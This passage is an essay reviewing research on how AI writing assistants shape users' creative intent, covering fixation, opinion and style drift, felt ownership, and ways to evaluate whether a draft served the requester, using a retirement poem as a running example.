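Defenders of the default can reply that many users want what it gives them. Someone who needs a poem in five minutes may be glad of warm, fluent verse. The guests at the party will hear only one retirement poem, so it doesn't matter to them that a thousand other families received something similar. The high win rates for trained models and rewritten prompts support this reply, although they come from judges and annotators rather than the people whose work it was.

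The strength of the reply depends on how much the minority loses. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that readers value a draft in their preferred style at 1, and that having to read two drafts instead of one lowers the value by 0.15. Two contrasting drafts are then worth 0.85 to everyone. If a reader who prefers spare prose values a lush draft at *x*, always writing lush prose is worth 0.6 + 0.4*x* on average, which exceeds 0.85 when *x* is above 0.625. A single polished draft is therefore better only if people who prefer another style still find it fairly good.

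The default works least well for a user who asked for something "a bit different", because that user wanted to avoid the usual style. Even Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste when the user hasn't specified anything. They object to a model that keeps following it after the user has asked for a grainy picture of a man who isn't smiling.

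## Whether the assistant's contributions change what the user wants

Suppose the user who asked for a retirement poem that is "a bit different" had vaguely pictured something tender. The assistant shows them a poem laid out as a train timetable, and they are delighted. The poem may have changed what they wanted, so their delight doesn't show that the assistant served their original wishes.

A draft can affect a user's wishes in three ways:

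| Effect | In the retirement poem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The timetable makes the user realise that the poem should amuse their father's workmates | They would still choose it if they had seen other drafts first |
| Anchoring | The user keeps the timetable because it came first | A different first draft would have led to a different choice |
| Unnoticed drift | After many cheerful suggestions, the user writes cheerfully about a father who wasn't cheerful | They don't know their view has moved, and might object if they did |

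Only recognition is clearly what the user came for. Someone who sees only the final choice can't tell the three apart, and the user may not be able to either. DiscoverLLM's simulated user can't help distinguish them, because it can only recognise wishes it already has.

### Fixation on early drafts

Designers who see an example tend to reproduce its features, even when encouraged not to, which researchers call design fixation. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people using AI image generators fixated more than people using traditional sources of inspiration, and produced fewer and less varied ideas. According to *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), people can also shift their fixation from an initial example to the AI's images. Similarly, a user might move away from the usual rhymes about golden years but then fixate on the assistant's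 idea about the timetable.

In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show users ideas before finished work. Their system, HAICo, first displays a grid of cards, each with a concept, a small picture and a short description. Users can edit the cards or add their own before turning one into a full image. Twenty-four people made posters on themes such as spending less time on phones, once with HAICo and once with ChatGPT. Both systems used the same image models.

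| Average per person | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas developed into images | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |
| Novelty of the final posters, out of 5 | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| Usefulness of the final posters | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People explored more ideas with HAICo and spent less effort adjusting each one. But the study compared two whole systems and did not measure fixation directly. The AI also supplied most of the starting ideas, so the extra novelty may have come partly from the AI. People could have become attached to the AI's first nine concepts instead of its first image.

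The interviews contain the best evidence of recognition. Thirteen participants said the cards helped them get started, and one explained that at first "you may not know what you really want". Another participant had asked for Mexican-style art, received a suggestion of Aztec style, and liked and used it. This person may have recognised a wish or just accepted a good suggestion. To find out, the researchers would have had to show other people a different suggestion first.

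Other tools have reduced fixation too. In *From Ideation to Refinement*, Mazumder and Rezwana reviewed 22 papers on AI in visual design. They describe several systems that widened the range of ideas people considered, but note that AI can also limit exploration, depending on how a system introduces it.

Contrasting options bring a different bias. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, asked 50 people to choose their favourite poster from sets of eight. When the posters ranged from very sparse to very busy, people picked one of the middle two 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the posters were similar, they did so 34% of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that variety draws people towards the middle.

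The comparison between the two kinds of set is weak because the similar sets had four posters at the central position and the researchers counted only two. If people chose the other two as often, the true figure would be about 68%. The 56% is more informative, although moderately busy posters may just look better than bare or cluttered ones. An assistant that offers a plain poem, a mildly odd one and a very odd one may therefore learn that the user likes the middle of whatever it offers.

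### Drift in opinions

The clearest evidence that people can shift without noticing comes from opinion writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a model set up to argue one side. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

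*Reactive Writers* examines how this happened, using 1,291 of those sessions and 19 new interviews. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds of the topic appearing in the essay 3.97 times as high. If 20% of writers would otherwise have mentioned addiction, seeing a suggestion about it would raise that share to about 50%. When only the words writers composed themselves are counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

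These factors probably exaggerate the influence, because the model based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. Someone who began writing about addiction would have received suggestions about it. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, since people were assigned their assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to harms such as addiction and loneliness.

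The interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said they had "deviated from my original neutral stance" but were "fine with it". That could be a considered change of mind, or a sign that people approve of whatever they end up writing. Professionals' confidence that they control their creative work may be equally weak evidence of where the ideas came from.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, measured the change in opinion more directly in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, everyone wrote about standardised tests, and some received suggestions in favour of them. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who received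 suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than the opinions of people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to strengthen their influence.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance. People who received biased suggestions moved away from their earlier views, and the control group did not. Warning people about the bias made no difference, either before or after they wrote. In contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning helped when people classified tissue samples. A warning may be easier to act on in that task because people can look for a right answer.

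The researchers in these studies deliberately biased the models, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Participants were also writing about public issues, so the results don't show that an ordinary assistant changes anyone's taste in poems.

### Drift in style

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested a model that nobody had told to take sides. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals.

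The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 is identical. AI suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing. Both shifts are small. They are also less certain than the researchers' statistics imply, because each text appeared in many of the pairs they compared.

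A classifier trained to tell Indian and American writers apart was right 90.6% of the time when they wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails weren't about food or festivals, so the AI's suggestions must have changed something subtler. Grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because corrections didn't reduce errors any more for Indians than for Americans.

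The study didn't measure whether people wanted the changes AI made to their writing. Indian writers may have preferred the new phrasing, or they may have accepted it to save time, as AI cut their average writing time by 35%. The difference matters for a retirement speech, because a son who wants his father's colleagues in Nagpur to recognise the man may not notice that the suggestions have made his father sound American.

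### Editing the assistant's poem or writing one together

The user's role may affect how much an assistant's draft influences them. *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024) describes two experiments on poetry. People were more creative when they wrote a poem alone than when they started from one by an AI. The researchers also compared people who edited an AI's poem with people who wrote one jointly with the AI. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* reports that experts scored these joint writers' creativity at 14.70 on average and the editors' at 12.53. The joint writers also had more confidence in their own creative ability (4.62 vs. 3.74).

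These scores don't measure whether a poem suited its writer, but they are consistent with the view that a complete draft leaves people less room for their own ideas. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a later review of work on creative thinking, calls it an open question which role works best. It found that the studies it discusses on AI-assisted idea generation did not directly compare having the AI generate and the person judge with having the two work as equals.

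*Borrowed or kept?* tested whether the order of work matters in an experiment on reasoning essays. Some people produced their own ideas before using AI, some adopted the AI's text directly, and others worked without AI. Everyone then wrote another essay unaided. Scores on a seven-point scale, compared with an essay from before the experiment, rose by 0.17 for those who started with their own ideas, fell by 0.49 for those who adopted AI text, and barely changed for those who worked without AI. The people who adopted AI text had also practised less, which could explain their decline. The analysis left out 241 of the 900 people who began, and essay scores are only loosely related to how well someone knows what poem they want.

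### When the work feels like the user's own

Felt ownership is the sense that a piece of work is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. If an assistant replaced the user's wishes with its own, one might expect the user to feel less ownership.

How much the user writes seems to affect how much they feel the text is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Some of this difference could be due to the type of document, since nobody wrote the same type with and without AI. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who wrote longer prompts felt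 more ownership of the resulting stories.

Making more of the decisions doesn't always make people feel more like the author. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) describes a tool that lets people make choices before the AI produces anything. Of seven participants, three felt more like the author than with their usual AI tool, three felt the same and one felt less so. Some who felt little ownership said that the AI's multiple-choice options had steered them. Apparently, choosing among options the AI wrote doesn't always feel like deciding, though seven participants are too few to establish much.

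Who writes first may also matter. *PeerPen* (2026) studied people writing supportive messages with AI help. Several who edited the AI's text described themselves as proofreaders. One participant felt most secure about ownership when they wrote a reply first and then used the AI to strengthen it.

Felt ownership is still a poor guide to whose wishes shaped the work. In *Who Owns the Text?*, writers' sense of ownership rose by 0.43 points when the AI imitated their style, even though they used about five percentage points more AI text. An experiment by Draxler and colleagues, which *Vibe Interventions* (2026) summarises, found no such increase from personalisation alone. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people who made only small edits to an AI's draft could still feel ownership of the result.

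Claiming authorship is also different from feeling ownership. When an AI wrote a whole postcard for people in Draxler and colleagues' research, they felt little ownership of it but did not credit the AI as the author. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) adds that people were readier to claim authorship of text written with an AI's help than with another person's. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites work by Wasi and colleagues in which people also claimed texts they didn't feel they owned, and felt less ownership of poems than of emails. So a son who signs the retirement poem may only be telling the guests that he is responsible for it, not that it says what he meant.

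### When influence is legitimate

One side argues that human collaborators change each other's aims all the time. A novelist may be grateful to an editor who persuaded her to cut a character. A brother who suggests a mock job advertisement for the retirement party influences the poem as much as any assistant would. Examples from people also cause fixation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research on online design contests in which showing designers the leading entries raised average quality but made the work much less original. On this view, someone who asks for help with an unfinished idea is inviting influence, and an assistant that avoided influencing them would be useless.

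The other side replies that the brother influences one poem, while an assistant may push millions of people in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people each have a friend who randomly raises or lowers their liking for rhyme by half a point. Most of these changes cancel out, and the average typically moves by about 0.5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.005 points. If one assistant raises everyone's liking by half a point, the average rises by 0.5, which is 100 times as much. Real friends share schools, songs and television, so their influences cancel out less than in this example.

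Mor Naaman, who worked on most of the drift studies above, applies the argument to elections in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, where he says moving 20,000 voters in one state could change the result. If many users came to like timetable poems, the harm would be far smaller. In creative work, the closest equivalent is the gradual loss of regional and personal ways of writing, which is more plausible because models' default outputs are similar.

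Critics also object that the influence is hard to see. The novelist knows that the editor wanted the character gone and can discount the advice. But in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, about three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

These objections call for different remedies. An assistant can make its influence easier to see by telling the user which choices it made, but writing will still become more alike if every user happily accepts the same idea. Giving different users different ideas reduces the sameness, but a user could still get stuck on the first idea they see. The comparison with human collaborators is strongest when the user knows what the assistant contributed, has real alternatives and can easily go back. An assistant that silently steers people is more like a pushy ghostwriter, whom people do object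 to.

### Keeping the user's first idea in view

A user can protect their own starting point by writing something before the assistant does. A short note, such as "He'd hate a fuss. Mention the cow.", is enough to compare later versions with. Naaman does this himself so he knows the seed of the idea is his.

Users who write down their own idea before seeing the assistant's can still be influenced by it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy before they saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. Writing first does leave a record of the original idea, so users can see what changed. But the assistant shouldn't insist on it, since some users have no idea yet and others have little time.

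When the assistant offers several short ideas, they should differ in kind, for example a timetable, a letter from the depot and a plain list of what he carried to work. If they only range from safe to strange, the user may settle on the middle one. Chen and Jiao suggest showing options in smaller groups, one after another, although they haven't tested this. For writing tools that complete sentences, *Reactive Writers* recommends showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or point of view would appear less often and off to the side.

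The assistant should also keep earlier versions easy to find. Nine people in the HAICo study said that ChatGPT's single thread made it hard to track or return to earlier ideas. Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026) also argue in *Assistance, Not Usurpation* for documenting the outputs of such collaborations so that the shared authorship is visible. Before the user prints the timetable poem, the assistant could put the note about the cow beside it and ask whether anything is missing. The user may well still prefer the timetable after comparing it with their first idea.

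## How to measure whether the intent was served

Suppose the assistant has written two poems for the father's retirement. One is a warm, rhymed tribute in four verses. The other is short and plain:

> Forty-one years on the 6.12.
> Rain, mostly.
> Once, a cow.

Suppose a son asks for a poem for a party, and 70 out of 100 strangers prefer the rhymed version to the plain one. The son keeps the plain one because everyone at the party knows about the cow. A developer would reach opposite conclusions about which poem served the request better depending on whether they counted the strangers' votes or looked at what the son kept.

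Researchers have at least seven ways to measure an assistant's creative work. The table applies each to these two poems, with invented results.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the two poems | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a known target | Similarity to a finished work, or hidden details recovered | None, because no target exists | Wishes that form during the work |
| Checklist | Stated requirements met | A tie, since both mark the retirement | Anything the son didn't say |
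| Outside readers | Which poem more people prefer | Rhymed, 70 to 30 | The son's taste and the family's stories |
| Model judge | Which poem a language model prefers | Rhymed, but the verdict may change with the order | The same, and the model adds biases of its own |
| User's satisfaction | The son's rating | Plain | Better poems he never saw |
| Behaviour | What he keeps, edits or discards | Plain, with one word changed | His reasons, such as a deadline |
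| Creativity Support Index | How well the tool supported his work | None, because it rates the tool | Whether the poem suits the occasion |

The first measure includes the recovered-detail and discovery scores from the studies of asking and showing. These scores require a simulated user with a hidden list of wishes.

Checklists work with real users, but a story can meet every stated requirement and still be dull. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) therefore has readers compare stories separately for following constraints and for overall quality. Longer checklists don't fully solve the problem. Spangher and colleagues compared their written criteria with their full model on groups of stories written for the same prompt. When the two picked different stories, the readers' favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's.

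### Average readers and the person who asked

Most benchmarks for creative work measure quality for an average reader. *LitBench* (2025) includes a prompt for a model judge to predict which of two stories would get more votes on Reddit. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), 15 annotators compared pictures made from other people's prompts, and the majority decided which picture fitted each prompt better. Neither method checks which result the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

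An average can look precise even when people disagree. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings twice, a week apart. Any two people's ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.2, while one person's ratings in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.71. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste accounted for about three-quarters of the variation that the researchers attributed to taste. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.92. For *n* raters with an average correlation of *r*, it is approximately:

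alpha = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 47 raters, about the number in each group, and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 9.4 / 10.2, or 0.92. Another 47 people would therefore produce nearly the same average ranking, but that ranking would be a poor guide to what any one of them likes.

Taste in poems may vary less from person to person than taste in abstract paintings. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes how the critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students respond to 13 poems and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. Later researchers reanalysed his data, ran two more studies with his poems, and found statistically significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales. Strangers' votes therefore provide some information about a poem, though statistically significant agreement can still be weak.

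Readers' ratings are least informative when their average is middling. In the story ratings in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers mostly agreed about the highest-rated stories but disagreed much more about those in the middle. A middling average may hide a few readers who love the story, and the son could be one of them.

Outside judgments are more useful for some questions than others. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals to compare AI-made images, videos, web pages and apps. The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed its prompt than about how appealing it looked. When all the outputs were usable, personal taste often decided the choice. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that models should be reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they don't. The study had about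 five evaluators in each field, so it gives only a rough idea of which qualities professionals agree on.

Telling outsiders more about the user helps only to a limited extent. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators judged programming answers on behalf of an imagined user and struggled to assess preferences they didn't share or fully understand. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own. Agreement ranged from no better than chance to a kappa of 0.45, less than halfway from chance to complete agreement.

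Outsiders may also agree with one another because they lack the same information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks and had the results rated by a simulated user, who knew the full need, and by an outside model judge, which hadn't seen the original task. Two human annotators, who hadn't seen the task either, agreed more with the outside judge than with the simulated user. But the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful results from failures.

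### Expert agreement and the requester's verdict

Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, developed by Teresa Amabile. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* sets out her rules. The judges have experience in the field and work independently. They see the works in random order and rate them against one another rather than against a fixed standard. They also rate qualities such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can separate these from creativity.

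*Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls the technique a "gold standard", but it depends on the experts agreeing. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts rated students' haiku, but they agreed so little (below 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement) that the researchers left the ratings out of their analysis.

Five poets could agree that the plain poem is more creative without knowing whether the father would enjoy it. The son wants a poem that is right for his father, and he can judge that without anyone's agreement. He is less able to judge whether it is original, because he hasn't seen the thousands of other retirement poems an assistant writes.

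The result also depends on who the outside readers are, so a benchmark should identify them rather than report only "human preference". In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, experts tended to give higher creativity ratings to pictures by more expert creators (a correlation of 0.24), while two groups of non-experts tended to give those pictures lower ratings (−0.35 and −0.28). Literary studies show a similar conflict. *The Reader is the Metric* cites work in which ordinary readers preferred AI-generated poems to Shakespeare's, but the writing-trained readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* preferred human passages unless the model had trained on the author's works.

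### How well model judges predict readers' choices

Model judges are cheaper than readers, but they can replace readers only if they make similar choices. To test this, Ying, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that judges would have to rely on creativity, style and emotional effect. Three trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

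The table shows how often different kinds of judge chose the annotators' favourite. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models that output only a score (average) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Three reward models that reason first (average) | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| The best of those three | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Fourteen general language models (average) | 55.5% | 52.0% |
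| The best general model in each language | 68.7% | 62.7% |

The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reward models that reason first, but only one of them scored that high, and only in English. The averages for the simpler reward models are also uncertain, because two of them have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Results for single genres are even less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts, but the published percentages are consistent with only about 25 pairs in each genre.

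A high score would still not show that a judge can predict what the son wants. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge matches the annotators, and *s* the share on which the son does. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the son's taste, the judge matches the son in this share of pairs:

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)

If the son agrees with the annotators 60% of the time, a judge with 68.7% accuracy matches him about 54% of the time. Even a judge that always agreed with the annotators would match him only 60% of the time.

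Newer models did little better in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The judges in its test on long texts, LongJudgeBench, included GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and averaged 57.8% on creative writing. The creative texts came from WritingPreferenceBench, so this result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. Neither benchmark tested the leading models of late 2026.

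Giving the judges a rubric barely changed their average accuracy on creative writing (from 57.7% to 57.8%) but raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports. Rubrics seem to help more when the task has clearer standards.

Some of the judges' choices also changed when Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts. Kimi-K2.6's choice changed for 11% of the creative pairs, GPT-5.2's for 46% and GPT-4o-mini's for 79%. A judge whose choice changes is right in one order and wrong in the other, so those pairs pull its accuracy towards 50%.

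DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 62% of pairs when the order was swapped, and its overall accuracy was 58.4%. If it gave no ties or invalid answers, and each reversed pair counts as half right, its accuracy on the other 38% was (0.584 − 0.31) / 0.38, or about 72%. A developer could therefore show each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that reverse. This doesn't help every judge, since the same calculation gives Kimi-K2.6 only about 57%.

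Model judges may also overestimate the benefit of personalisation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people judged personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated them as better. A developer who relied on model judges could conclude that a taste profile was working when people saw no improvement.

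### What small judges learn from training

Training makes models' writing more predictable, and reward models can penalise unusual images. A model judge might also learn to reward predictable stories, in which case an assistant that became more original would score the same or lower.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models. They had each model write stories at several stages of its training, and judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They measured predictability by the probability another model gave each successive piece of text. By this measure, training made OLMo-2's stories 7–9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24–25% less surprising.

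The judges' taste changed much less. In the main estimates, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story as the better one. The study used only ten story prompts, so its data allow for an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. The findings may also not apply to larger judges.

Training had clearer effects on the judges' other tendencies. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families became more likely to pick longer stories and stories shown in their preferred display position. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges became more likely to pick longer stories, while OLMo-2's became more likely to pick shorter ones.

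The phrase "more creative" also lost its stable meaning after training. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies that had the same words in random order. Before training, the two models chose the real story as more creative 95% and 88% of the time. After training, most of the resulting judges did little better than chance, and one chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All of them could still pick out the real story when asked which was better.

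In another check, which matters more for intent, one of two stories answered a different prompt, and the judges preferred the relevant story only 50–70% of the time. A judge this insensitive to the prompt can't establish whether a poem did what the user asked. Developers can test any judge similarly before trusting it, for example by including a poem about a dentist among the train driver's poems.

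### What the user's ratings and edits add

A draft that outside evaluators rate highly can still be a worse starting point for the person who has to use it, even when the text is short and practical. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people correct summaries written by four early language models. People made the fewest edits to TextDavinci's summaries, about 12 per summary compared with 16 for TextBabbage's, and rated TextDavinci the most helpful. But outside evaluators judged TextBabbage's unedited summaries the most accurate and relevant.

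The number of edits is an ambiguous sign of whether a draft served the user's intent. The son might leave the rhymed poem untouched because he likes it or because the party starts in ten minutes. He might also rewrite half of the plain one because it gave him a better idea. Developers can learn more by recording whether he used the poem and asking why he changed it.

Users can also be wrong about how much an assistant helped. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, people solved crosswords with the same four models. On one puzzle, people using TextDavinci were more likely to find their model helpful but less likely to enter correct answers. A poem has no answer key, so a similar mistake would be harder to detect.

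Questionnaires such as the Creativity Support Index cover more of the experience. Users rate a tool on exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort. They then compare these factors in pairs to show which matter most for the task, which sets each rating's weight in a score out of 100. The ratings can show that a tool was tiring or left no room to explore. But the son might enjoy an hour with the assistant and still use neither poem, or get the right poem from a process he found dull.

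### A test that combines the measures

A better test would keep the requester's verdict at the centre and use the other measures to help explain it. For the retirement poem, it could work like this:

1. The son records the facts and his wish before seeing a draft. He marks what is firm, what is tentative and what he doesn't know.
2. He works with the assistant being tested. A second system also writes a poem, using the same facts and any answers he gave.
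3. He sees both finished poems in random order, without learning which system wrote which. He chooses one, neither or no preference, and only then compares them with his note.
4. Outside readers and a model judge compare the same poems, so that the developer can see how well their choices predict his.
5. A week after the party, he says which poem he used and what he changed. He then chooses again between the original versions.

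Comparing a poem with one made by another method matters because a high rating for the first doesn't show that the other method would have done worse. Hiding where the poems came from also matters. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers rated poems they believed were by AI at 1.6 for imaginativeness, compared with 2.5 for poems they believed were by people. Part of this gap may exist because readers assumed that poems they disliked were by AI.

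The son may still recognise the assistant's poem by an idea they discussed. Giving both systems the facts and answers he supplied leaves him fewer clues, but the second system then benefits from the first one's questions. To test whether those questions helped, the developer should give the second system only the original request and the facts in the son's note.

The second choice is a check on first impressions. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, readers who reflected on the stories raised their creativity ratings by 0.30 for those with a clinical tone and lowered them by 0.21 for melancholic ones. Some changes of choice will be random, since participants in Leder and colleagues' study didn't repeat their own ratings exactly. Asking some requesters to choose again on the same day would show how much people's choices vary without new experience of the poem.

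The note helps interpret the result but shouldn't override it. If the son asked for something tender and twice chooses the timetable, his wish may have changed during the work. The test would show that his choice lasted, but not whether he would have made it without the assistant.

One son's choice is weak evidence about an assistant in general. If 60 of 100 requesters prefer its poem, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50–70%, so the advantage could be negligible. At the same 60% preference rate, about 400 requesters would narrow the interval to 55–65%. Each would need a real occasion for a poem, which makes this test much more expensive than asking a model judge.

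Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment comes closest to this design. It combined wishes recorded in advance with a blind comparison, but it tested general conversation, not finished creative work. In Wen and colleagues' study of picture questions, people judged designs they had requested, but had no blind alternative to compare them with. Lee and colleagues compared users' experience with outsiders' ratings, and Leder and colleagues asked people to rate the same works again after a week. A developer could start with a small version of the full test by offering volunteers two unlabelled poems and asking a week later which one they used.
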